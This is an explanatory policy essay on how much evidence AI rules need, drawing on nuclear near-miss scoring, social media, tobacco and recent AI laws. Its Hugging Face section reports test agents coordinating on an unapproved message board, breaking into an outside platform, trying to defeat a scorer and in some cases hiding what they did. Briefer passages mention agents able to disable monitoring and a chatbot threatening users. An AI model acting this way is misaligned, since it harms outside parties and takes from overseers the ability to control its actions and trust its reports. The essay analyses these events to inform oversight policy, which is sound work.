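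Compute has advantages as a first filter. A developer can calculate it before training starts, which gives more warning than any test of the finished model. It also isn't affected if the model detects an evaluation and behaves differently. A compute threshold exempts small companies, which can't afford training runs large enough to reach it.

Training compute is an even less direct measure of danger than a test score. It doesn't distinguish a model trained on poetry from one trained on virology, and a small specialist model could be more dangerous than a large general one. Developers can also improve a model after training by giving it tools or more time to reason. A fixed threshold becomes outdated as training methods improve. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every eight months, a model that needed 10^26 operations today would need only 10^25 in a little over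 two years, and could fall below a threshold that had covered an equally capable model.

Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds of this kind "often imperfect but necessary". They want policymakers to be able to replace the measure as well as update the number. A sensible use of compute is to decide which developers must run capability tests, with any judgement about danger based on the test results.

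### A leading indicator for social media

Nobody set thresholds like these for Facebook or Instagram in their early years. User numbers and hours of use were available, but like training compute, they measure scale and reveal little about harm. Depression rates can reveal harm, but only after it has begun.

Regulators could have tested the products directly. An official could have opened an account posing as a 13-year-old and recorded how many adult strangers sent messages in the first week, or how soon the feed showed posts about self-harm. Such a test would not have required a cohort study or company data. It would have given warning of the unwanted sexual advances that young teenagers later reported in Instagram's own survey. The results would have supported a rule about messages from strangers, but they could not have predicted the effect on depression or polarization, which depends on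 how millions of people respond to the product and to each other.

For depression, night-time use would have been a reasonable surrogate to try, because platforms could record it from the start and lost sleep is a plausible route to harm. Participants' symptoms got worse when researchers filtered hostile posts out of their feeds. A regulator who had used the number of such posts as a surrogate, which might have seemed equally reasonable, would have made the same mistake as the doctors who prescribed encainide.

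## Incidents and near misses as early warnings

Capability tests measure what a model can do under conditions the testers choose. Regulators can also learn from what has already gone wrong, including events that did little damage but could have done much more. Airlines and nuclear power plants report such near misses because major accidents are too rare to learn enough from.

### How nuclear regulators score a near miss

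The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began analysing near misses systematically in summer 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). The NRC looks for accident precursors, which are events or faults that could have damaged a reactor's core if other things had also gone wrong. Its staff read plants' failure reports and estimate the chance that each failure would have led to core damage. If that chance is at least one in a million, the NRC counts the failure as a precursor.

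Analysts make this estimate with an event tree, a diagram of the ways an accident could develop. *An interpretation of accident precursor data* explains that they start from the failures that happened and ask which additional failures would have been needed to cause an accident.

The NRC's precursors for 2024 include a backup diesel generator at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania that was out of order for 96 days. Suppose the same thing happened at a simpler plant with only two backup generators. Core damage would require three more things to go wrong:

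1. The plant loses its outside electricity supply. If this happens once every 25 years on average, the chance in 96 days is about 1%.
2. The remaining generator fails to start (5%).
3. The operators can't restore power or cool the core another way in time (2%).

The score is 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000. If both generators had been working, both would have had to fail, and the chance would have been 1 in 2 million. Nearly all of the risk therefore came from the broken generator. The event would count as a precursor, but its score is far below 1 in 1,000, the level at which ETSON (2013), a network of European nuclear safety organisations, calls a precursor significant.

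A record without accidents gives only an upper limit on the risk, by the rule of three, whereas precursor scores give an estimate. Analysts can also add the scores. The NRC programme's first study, covering 1969 to 1979, found 52 events that scored above 1 in 1,000, according to the NRC's *RPA Meeting Minutes* (1983). The scores of those events alone add up to at least 0.05 expected cases of core damage.

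One objection is that frequent minor events may have different causes from rare major ones. A factory where fewer workers cut their fingers isn't necessarily less likely to explode. Precursor analysis partly avoids this problem because it scores only events that could lead to core damage. Sometimes minor and major events do share a cause. In 2002 the NRC expected to count five cases of cracking around the control rods as precursors. That year it was also analysing damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where acid leaking through such cracks had eaten deep into the reactor's lid.

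But an event tree includes only accidents someone has thought of. Nuclear engineers know how a reactor is built and how often its parts fail, while nobody has drawn a reliable event tree for a new AI model.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with weaker safeguards than it uses for released products. The test used AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little human direction. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

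OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through a message board that OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve, so they worked together on ways to cheat. They could already produce the right answers, but they wrote in their reasoning that they expected the automated scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. They said they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never set up the check they were trying to defeat, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

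Agents also recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and joined it anyway. In about 7% of the records METR examined, an agent disguised what it had done. All the cases METR found were small tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that it disclosed every removal important to the conclusions. METR also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some decisions about the text.

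OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the break-in a "warning shot" for the company and the world. It blames several patterns in the agents' behaviour, including cheating for higher scores, persisting with impossible tasks and adopting one another's goals. OpenAI's training may have made this behaviour worse, because it sometimes rewarded agents that got around restrictions.

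OpenAI had several earlier warnings. The dates below come from its own account, except that of the June alert, which comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission |
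| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, but staff decide not to stop the test |
| 4 July | The agents' activity causes an outage, which OpenAI repairs before it resumes testing |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |

The people who handled the outage did not know how much the agents had been communicating. On 17 July, after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI now accepts that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

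California sued OpenAI on 16 November. In the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", dismisses talk of "rogue" AI, and blames OpenAI for testing models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

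California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state's claims are still allegations, but OpenAI's own timeline supports the charge that it missed warnings.

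### A cautious and an alarmed reading

On a cautious reading, the break-in is mainly evidence of careless testing. OpenAI asked its agents to hack, weakened their safeguards and gave some of them impossible tasks in an environment with security flaws. Models have cheated on tests for years. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". The 1,200 agents on the message board were a small minority of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. Better isolation and solvable tasks might be enough to prevent a repeat.

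An alarmed reader would blame the agents themselves. Nobody told them to attack another company, yet more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board before the attack quickly joined in. OpenAI took a week to find out. These agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, but a later model might put the same effort into fooling people. According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during testing, so the cause is unlikely to be one company's carelessness.

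The 90% figure suggests that once some agents start an attack, others in the same position will readily help. It doesn't measure how a typical agent would behave, because the agents that found the message board were usually the ones with impossible tasks.

Both readings fit what happened in July, but they differ on how close it came to something much worse, which is what a precursor score estimates. The numbers in this table are invented to show how far apart the scores could be.

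| What else would have had to go wrong | Cautious guess | Alarmed guess |
|---|---|---|
| The agents pursue something that could do grave damage | 1% | 20% |
| Nobody stops them in time | 1% | 30% |
| The damage is catastrophic | 10% | 20% |
| All three | 1 in 100,000 | 1.2%, or about 1 in 80 |

On the nuclear scale, the cautious guess would make the break-in an ordinary precursor, like the broken generator, while the alarmed guess would put it well above the level for a significant precursor. A nuclear analyst can look up how often backup generators fail, but AI agents have no comparable records, so nobody can say which guess is closer to the truth.

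Experiments could narrow the disagreement between the cautious and alarmed readings of the break-in. METR's investigation did not cover whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. Researchers could run the same model in a properly isolated copy of the test with solvable tasks, an explicit ban on touching outside systems, or work unrelated to hacking. The cautious reading would look better if the behaviour disappeared, and the alarmed reading would look better if agents kept breaking the rules together even when people would obviously get hurt.

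METR could not try this because it had no access to the internal model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use that model either.

Details of the other 80 or so incidents would also help. The count alone is nearly useless unless we know how many tests OpenAI ran and what it counts as losing control. Eighty agents that each opened a forbidden web page would be much less worrying than 80 attacks on other companies. California alleges that OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents.

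### Who has to report an incident

Bommasani and colleagues recommend adverse event reporting, which collects reports of harm from AI products in use. They argue that even perfectly designed safety policies can't prevent every serious harm, so governments need to learn what goes wrong in practice. Existing regulators could then use their current powers to deal with many of the problems, and the reports would show where they need new ones. The proposal concentrates on what happens after a product's release, but the Hugging Face attack happened during internal testing, so a reporting system that began at release would have missed it.

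California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, also did not cover the escape of OpenAI's models from their sandbox. The law requires the largest developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. These reports go to the state, not to the public. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the requirement covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but it defines these mainly by harm that has already occurred.

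A nuclear regulator with rules like these would not have heard about the generator at Susquehanna. If California's 15-day deadline had applied to any agent that escaped its test environment, OpenAI would have had until about mid-June, almost a month before the attack, to report what its staff saw in late May. The report would have helped only if someone had understood it, and OpenAI's own security staff did not recognize the significance of later signs.

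Without a duty to report, companies decide whether to disclose incidents. Microsoft fixed Bing Chat after it threatened users in 2023 but, as Casper and colleagues complain, never published a report on the problem. METR wants AI companies to systematically log their agents' misbehaviour and investigate the worst cases, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

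Lower reporting thresholds would require companies to file many reports about trivial events, and officials could overlook the important ones. The risk of lawsuits can also discourage companies from looking for problems, as with Meta's internal research. California's complaint, for example, cites OpenAI's published findings about agents that could disable monitoring. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by limiting penalties for incidents that a company reports promptly and fully, while punishing concealment more severely. This protection would have to be narrow, so that careless companies could not escape the consequences just by reporting an incident.

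### Harms without near misses

No reporting system can warn of a harm that has no precursors. Instagram could have collected reports of unwanted sexual advances from the start, but a teenager who becomes slightly unhappier over three years has no incident to report. Someone using AI to plan a biological attack might prepare in private and succeed at the first attempt. A model good enough at hiding its behaviour would also leave nothing to report.

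A lack of incidents is only partly reassuring, even if companies report everything they see, because some catastrophes could happen without warning. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 1%, and half of that risk comes from accidents that would produce near misses first. If a reliable reporting system recorded no near misses, the estimate should fall to about 0.5%, because their absence is no evidence about the other half.

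## How much evidence an AI rule should need

Even with good capability tests and complete incident reports, legislators will have to vote on some AI rules before anyone knows how dangerous the technology is. This problem became a public dispute over SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in August 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophes that no AI system had yet caused. Many opponents asked for "evidence-based" policy instead. Transformer's *What would evidence based AI policy* objected that the subtext of this demand was to leave catastrophic risks alone until we learn more.

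### A high standard for committal rules

Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) gave a careful version of the opponents' position in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, published a few days before Governor Newsom decided on the bill. They wrote that if policymakers want "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard". They feared that a major law written without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good. They did not define "highly committal" or say how high the standard should be.

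They still wanted governments to act, and called for research on marginal risk and an early-warning system that combines laboratory tests with reports of misuse. They also proposed a blueprint of responses to possible developments, such as a new capability or a demonstrated harm.

Suppose one senator expects AI to enable huge cyberattacks within a year, and another thinks it never will. They won't agree on a restriction today, but both could vote for one that takes effect only when a model passes an agreed test of whether it can enable such attacks. The sceptical senator would expect the rule to impose almost no burden, because no model would ever pass.

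The blueprint works only if somebody runs the test and reports the result honestly, and for now the companies that a rule would restrict hold most of the evidence that could justify it. Bommasani and his co-authors favoured more transparency but thought the details, such as which companies should disclose what, needed further study.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues build their case on this problem. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their AI systems, from process rules, which limit how developers do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a required nutrition label is a process rule. They argue that ignorance about AI's risks can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules help governments learn.

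They list 15 goals for such rules. Under some of them, developers would have to:

- register frontier models with the government, including models they do not plan to release;
- assess the risks themselves and have an independent party do so too;
- document how they could shut a model down;
- report regularly on how people use a model after its release and what effects it has.

By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 goals as of February 2025. The United States and Britain had each adopted one, which was to set up a government institute that studies AI.

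Mandatory documentation could also reduce companies' incentive not to look for harm, which the lawsuits against Meta may have strengthened. Lawyers commonly advise engineers not to put dangers in writing, because a plaintiff may later show what they wrote to a jury. Casper and his co-authors want every frontier developer to write down its risks and precautions, and want courts to be able to compare one company's documents with its competitors'. A company with nothing on file would then look worse than one that had found a problem and dealt with it.

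Developers may object that all this is too burdensome. Casper and his co-authors reply that process rules cost far less than substantive ones, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do the most demanding things on the list. That is convincing for registration, where the worst outcome is some unnecessary paperwork, but less so for independent audits. If a company must finish a three-month audit before releasing a model, the rule amounts to a three-month ban. Promises from three of the richest developers are also weak evidence of what a small one can afford.

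Another worry is that information gathered under process rules will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and his co-authors answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded legislators, and that people in a democracy should not be kept from knowing about the products they use.

This answer assumes that the information is balanced. A register of incidents would include people whom a chatbot encouraged to harm themselves, but hardly anyone files a report when a chatbot talks someone out of it. Legislators who saw only the register would overestimate the danger, even if every entry were accurate. Process rules should therefore also require data on how many people use a product and how many benefit, which the regular reports on use and effects could include.

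### The comparison with tobacco

Casper and colleagues quote three appeals for more evidence without naming the speakers, and ask readers to guess who made each one. The appeals are hard to tell apart, though one is from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, another is from a 1990 paper opposing action on climate change, and the third is from members of Congress who opposed SB 1047.

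But asking for more evidence can be reasonable in one case and unreasonable in another. In the California report on frontier AI, Bommasani and colleagues describe strong studies from the 1950s linking smoking to lung cancer, including one that found a death rate 52% higher among smokers. The US Surgeon General formally accepted the link in 1964, so the doctor was asking for evidence that already existed. Nobody had comparable evidence about AI catastrophes in 2024.

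Tobacco is a better precedent for disclosure. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while they paid for public statements that emphasized doubt. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a line on each packet warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Legislators could have required the companies to publish their internal studies without first proving that cigarettes cause cancer, and the studies would have helped to prove it. The California report adds that it doesn't assume AI companies have the same motives.

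Casper and his co-authors also object that five of the 17 signatories of the 2024 appeal for a high standard had industry ties that the appeal did not list. One was Meta's vice-president of AI research. Readers should have been told, but the fact that some signatories might profit from a high standard does not weaken the argument for one.

### Whether earlier rules would have helped with social media

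People who say governments waited too long to regulate social media usually assume that earlier rules would have made things better. *Will AI Regulation “Avoid Past Mistakes” or Just Make Different Ones?*, a January 2025 paper from the Washington think tank ITIF, disputes this. Americans still disagree about what a better internet would look like, with some wanting platforms to remove more posts and others fewer. Even a shared goal may not be enough. Congress has tried for years to pass a privacy law but is deadlocked over details such as whether individuals can sue.

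Laws can also have unintended effects. American Action Forum's *Lessons from Past Technopanics for Current Social Media Debates* cites FOSTA and SESTA, two bills against online sex trafficking that made websites liable for knowingly assisting it. Tumblr responded by banning all sexually explicit material, legal or not. ITIF adds that such regulation can endanger sex workers.

These are good reasons to doubt that Congress could have written a wise law on teenagers and Instagram in 2010, but they are much weaker objections to a rule that would have produced evidence. People who disagreed about free speech could still have agreed that Facebook should let independent researchers study its effects. ITIF does not believe that waiting was always right either, since it thinks Congress should have passed a privacy law years ago.

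The American Action Forum also argues that fears of new technology, including past fears of novels, video games and electricity, follow a cycle. Researchers look for the harms people already fear, journalists report the studies that seem to confirm them, and alarm grows until users and companies adapt.

The cycle describes part of the social media debate well, but we can't use a list of past panics to estimate how often alarms are false, because it leaves out tobacco, asbestos and leaded petrol, where the alarm was justified. Even if three-quarters of such alarms were false, a new one would have a 25% chance of being true, which could be enough to justify a rule that imposes little burden. The argument also relies on people having time to adapt, as they did with video games, and they might not have it in a catastrophe that happens without warning.

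### Resilience as an alternative to restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe meaningless. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that others can reasonably reject. They prefer "no regret" policies, such as early-warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, which would help whether or not AI turns out to be very dangerous.

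Casper and his co-authors also include most of these policies among their 15 proposed goals, although they quote Narayanan and Kapoor as part of the camp they are arguing against. The two sides largely agree about process rules and differ more over when a government may restrict what companies build or release.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient, meaning better able to withstand and recover from harm. Governments could require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences, or help hospitals find flaws in their software. These defences work whether or not an attacker used AI. A policy that relies on keeping powerful models away from attackers could fail as soon as one such model leaked.

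The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026) argues that a restriction needs a stronger justification if it targets harm that has not happened yet, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of making laws. The paper gives the example of encryption, which the US government once tried to restrict because it might help criminals. Encryption later made online banking and shopping possible, benefits that would have been very hard to count in advance.

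The California report draws a different lesson from the history of the internet. The internet's designers built the early network for a small, trusted community, although researchers were already warning about security in the 1970s. In 1988 a student's runaway program infected 5 to 10% of connected computers within a day, and many of the weaknesses remained as the network grew. Adding better security early might have been cheap. But a more tightly controlled network might have grown more slowly, so this history does not show that early rules would have done more good than harm.

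Resilience takes time to build, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that governments have done little to build it. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their expectation that advanced AI will spread slowly. If AI spreads faster than hospitals can repair their software, defences will come too late. Better defences would also do little against a disaster that left few people alive to recover.

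Their point about burdening people who are not responsible is a good argument against withholding a useful model from everyone because a terrorist might misuse it. In the Hugging Face case, it is a weak argument against a rule on how OpenAI isolates its agents, because that rule would burden the company that created the danger.

### "More likely than not" and the cost of each error

Haidt and Rausch base the standard of evidence on how much harm each kind of error would do. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt because convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one, while civil courts require only that a claim be "more likely than not" true because neither error is consistently worse. Haidt and Rausch want readers to judge social media by the civil standard. They think a false alarm would mainly make children wait until 16 for an account, whereas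 a missed harm would leave millions of them with more mental illness, self-harm and victimization.

We can write the reasoning as a formula. Let F be the cost of restricting a product that is in fact safe, and M the net cost of failing to restrict one that is harmful. If p is the probability that the product is harmful, restricting it is worthwhile when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M).

If missing a real harm and raising a false alarm are equally bad, a rule is justified when the probability that the harm is real is above 50%, which is the standard of proof in civil cases. That threshold falls to 10% if a missed harm is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and rises to 90% if the reverse is true.

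By this formula, Haidt and Rausch ask for more evidence than their argument requires. If a missed harm is far worse than a false alarm, the standard of proof should be well below "more likely than not".

However, M includes only the harm that a restriction would prevent. Suppose that social media, if harmful, reduces teenagers' wellbeing by 10 units, and that an age limit reduces it by 1 unit whether or not social media is harmful. If the limit prevents all the harm, it is worthwhile when p is above 10%. If it prevents a fifth of the harm, teenagers gain 2 units but lose 1 to the limit, so M falls to 1 and p must be above 50%. If it prevents only a tenth, it is not worthwhile even when the harm is certain. Australia's early results therefore matter as much as the research on depression, although children who evade a limit also avoid some of the loss it causes.

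Haidt and Rausch may also underestimate F. A teenager who has few friends nearby could lose more than an account.

The civil standard transfers fairly well to some harms from AI. Researchers can study whether companion chatbots make teenagers lonelier by following those who already use them, and a mistaken limit on some features would be fairly easy to reverse.

A fixed standard of proof works poorly for decisions about whole models, because the costs of errors vary so much. Suppose that blocking a safe model for a year would cost $50 billion in lost benefits, such as delayed treatments and better software. If releasing a harmful model would cost a net $10 billion, the government should block the model only if the probability that it is harmful is above 83%. If releasing it would cost a net $1 trillion, the threshold falls to about 5%. The threshold is also about 5% for a disclosure rule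 that would cost $50 million and save a net $1 billion if the model were harmful. The same evidence can therefore be enough to justify a disclosure rule but far too weak to justify a ban, unless the possible harm is enormous.

Supporters of an AI rule should not have to show that a catastrophe is more likely than not. Nuclear regulators require containment buildings even for reactors that will probably never melt down. Requiring that the risk is probably high enough to justify the rule can also block worthwhile rules. In the earlier example, the rule is worthwhile if the annual risk of catastrophe is above 1 in 300. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the annual risk is 5% and a 60% chance that it is zero. The risk is then probably below 1 in 300, but the average is 2%, six times the level needed to justify the rule.

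Nobody can check such probabilities, so the formula is more useful for ranking rules than for setting an exact threshold. A rule that would do little harm if the danger turned out not to be real needs less evidence than one that would do a lot, however likely the danger is.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047 consisted mostly of process rules, such as written safety plans and yearly audits. But an important substantive rule would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as an attack with mass casualties.

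Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He asked for empirical evidence and objected that the bill selected models by size and cost rather than by whether people used them in risky settings. But he did not insist on observed harm, and he agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

The California report that he requested came out in June 2025 and took no position on any bill. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that AI had improved rapidly since the veto and that evidence of some dangers had grown. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had triggered the company's early warning for models that could help with cyberattacks. The new evidence came mainly from tests and company reports rather than from disasters.

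Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53. Both bills use the same compute threshold, 10^26 operations, so better evidence for that number can't explain why he accepted the second one. The bills impose different duties. SB 53 requires developers to publish safety plans and follow them, but it doesn't let the state block a model for posing what it considers an unreasonable risk.

New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating amendments that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's.

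| Law | What triggers the duties | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Training that uses more than 10^26 operations and costs over $100 million | Have a safety plan and a way to shut the model down, undergo yearly audits, and do not release models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| SB 53 (California) | Training that uses more than 10^26 operations, with further duties for developers whose annual revenue is above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety plan, publish a report on each new model, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
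| RAISE Act (New York) | Similar compute threshold, and annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety plan, report serious incidents within 72 hours | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| AI Act (European Union), rules on models with systemic risk | Training that uses more than 10^25 operations, or a decision by the European Commission | Test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

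All of these laws are anticipatory regulation, because none requires a catastrophe to happen first. Harm matters mainly for the duty to report incidents. None of the laws uses a test result as its main trigger, although the European Commission can consider a model's capabilities when deciding whether to add it to the list.

The European duties are the most demanding. A developer must reduce the risks it finds, and the Commission can order it to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In California, the maximum is $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold.

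The two state laws fit the argument for process rules, but a company largely writes the safety plan it has to follow. If the plan is vague, regulators will learn little and have trouble proving a violation. Casper and his co-authors would reduce this problem by requiring independent assessments.

### Federal pre-emption and Britain's plans

Congress could still replace the state laws with a federal one, which lawyers call pre-emption, and it has more power to override them than the president or a federal agency does. President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI anyway. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt at pre-emption since then and argues that no president or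 agency can erase state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives published a draft bill. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would stop states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). A safety group objected that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

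Senators have discussed a stronger law. Rozen (2026) reported in September that it would give developers a "duty of care" to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks (*US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). The government could also block the release of certain models. A company could challenge that decision in federal court, and the law would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The negotiators had not published a text by then and disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Gold (2026) expected a difficult path for the bill but considered it the most likely route to federal action in 2026 (*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*).

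If such a law passes, the standard of proof may matter more than the power to block. A government that thinks a new model has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe will lose in court if it must show that a catastrophe is more likely than not. If it only has to show that the developer has not ruled out a serious danger, it may win nearly every case, because no current test can rule out every danger. A workable law would need a standard between the two, such as specific evidence that a model has a dangerous capability and that its safeguards do not work.

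The same month, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined a coalition letter to the Senate's leaders. The coalition argued that transparency would keep falling short without binding government standards, and that Congress should let states go further. The recent incidents give this argument some support, because OpenAI's staff saw warning signs at Hugging Face weeks in advance and the tests continued. Publishing those signs might have alerted others, but only a requirement to stop the test would have directly prevented the attack.

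Weaker federal tobacco rules overrode stronger state efforts to protect smokers, which is a warning about pre-emption. But a developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest state could end up setting rules for everyone. California's rules on training a model, for example, affect New Yorkers who use it. Because states share the same models, researchers can learn less from differences between states than they did from Facebook's launch. Requirements such as break reminders for teenagers can still differ from state to state.

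In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the mix of state laws to survive November's midterm elections. Democratic control of both chambers of Congress from January could still bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

Britain has a government institute that tests AI models but no general AI law. In November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, indicated that an international agreement on principles should come before a dedicated British bill. His proposals for that agreement include risk disclosure, independent checks and human control of AI. The first two are process rules, but human control could require substantive ones.

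### Matching the evidence to the rule

The evidence a rule needs should depend on how much harm a mistake would do and how easily a government could correct it. The table applies this standard to the main types of rule. The last column is a judgement rather than a calculation, and it assumes the government will review the rule and repeal it if the danger turns out to be small.

| Type of rule | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a missed harm | Reversibility | Evidence needed |
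|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration, disclosure, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Paperwork and some loss of secrecy | Regulators learn of a danger late or never | Easy to repeal, though published secrets stay public | A plausible way the harm could happen |
| Required tests and independent audits | Money, and weeks or months of delay | Developers release models without knowing what they can do | Easy to repeal, but the lost time is gone | A plausible harm, and a test that measures something relevant to it |
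| Narrow safeguards, such as a crisis protocol or a filter for weapons questions | Some blocked questions and extra computing | People in crisis get bad advice, or attackers get help | Easy to loosen | Tests or reports that leave a serious danger open |
| Age limits and bans on features people already use | Lost friendships, information or support | Harm continues among many users | The law is easy to change, but lost years of friendship are not easy to replace | Harm more likely than not, and a trial or comparison suggesting that the limit reduces it |
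| Blocking the release of one model | Delayed treatments and other benefits | From minor damage to a catastrophe | The government can lift the block, but some losses from delay are permanent | Specific evidence about that model: strong if the possible harm is limited, and well below "more likely than not" if it is catastrophic |
| A lasting ban or licensing system for a whole class of AI | Very large, including less competition and research | Possibly catastrophic | Hard to undo once companies and agencies depend on it | Strong evidence of a grave danger, and good reason to think narrower rules would fail |
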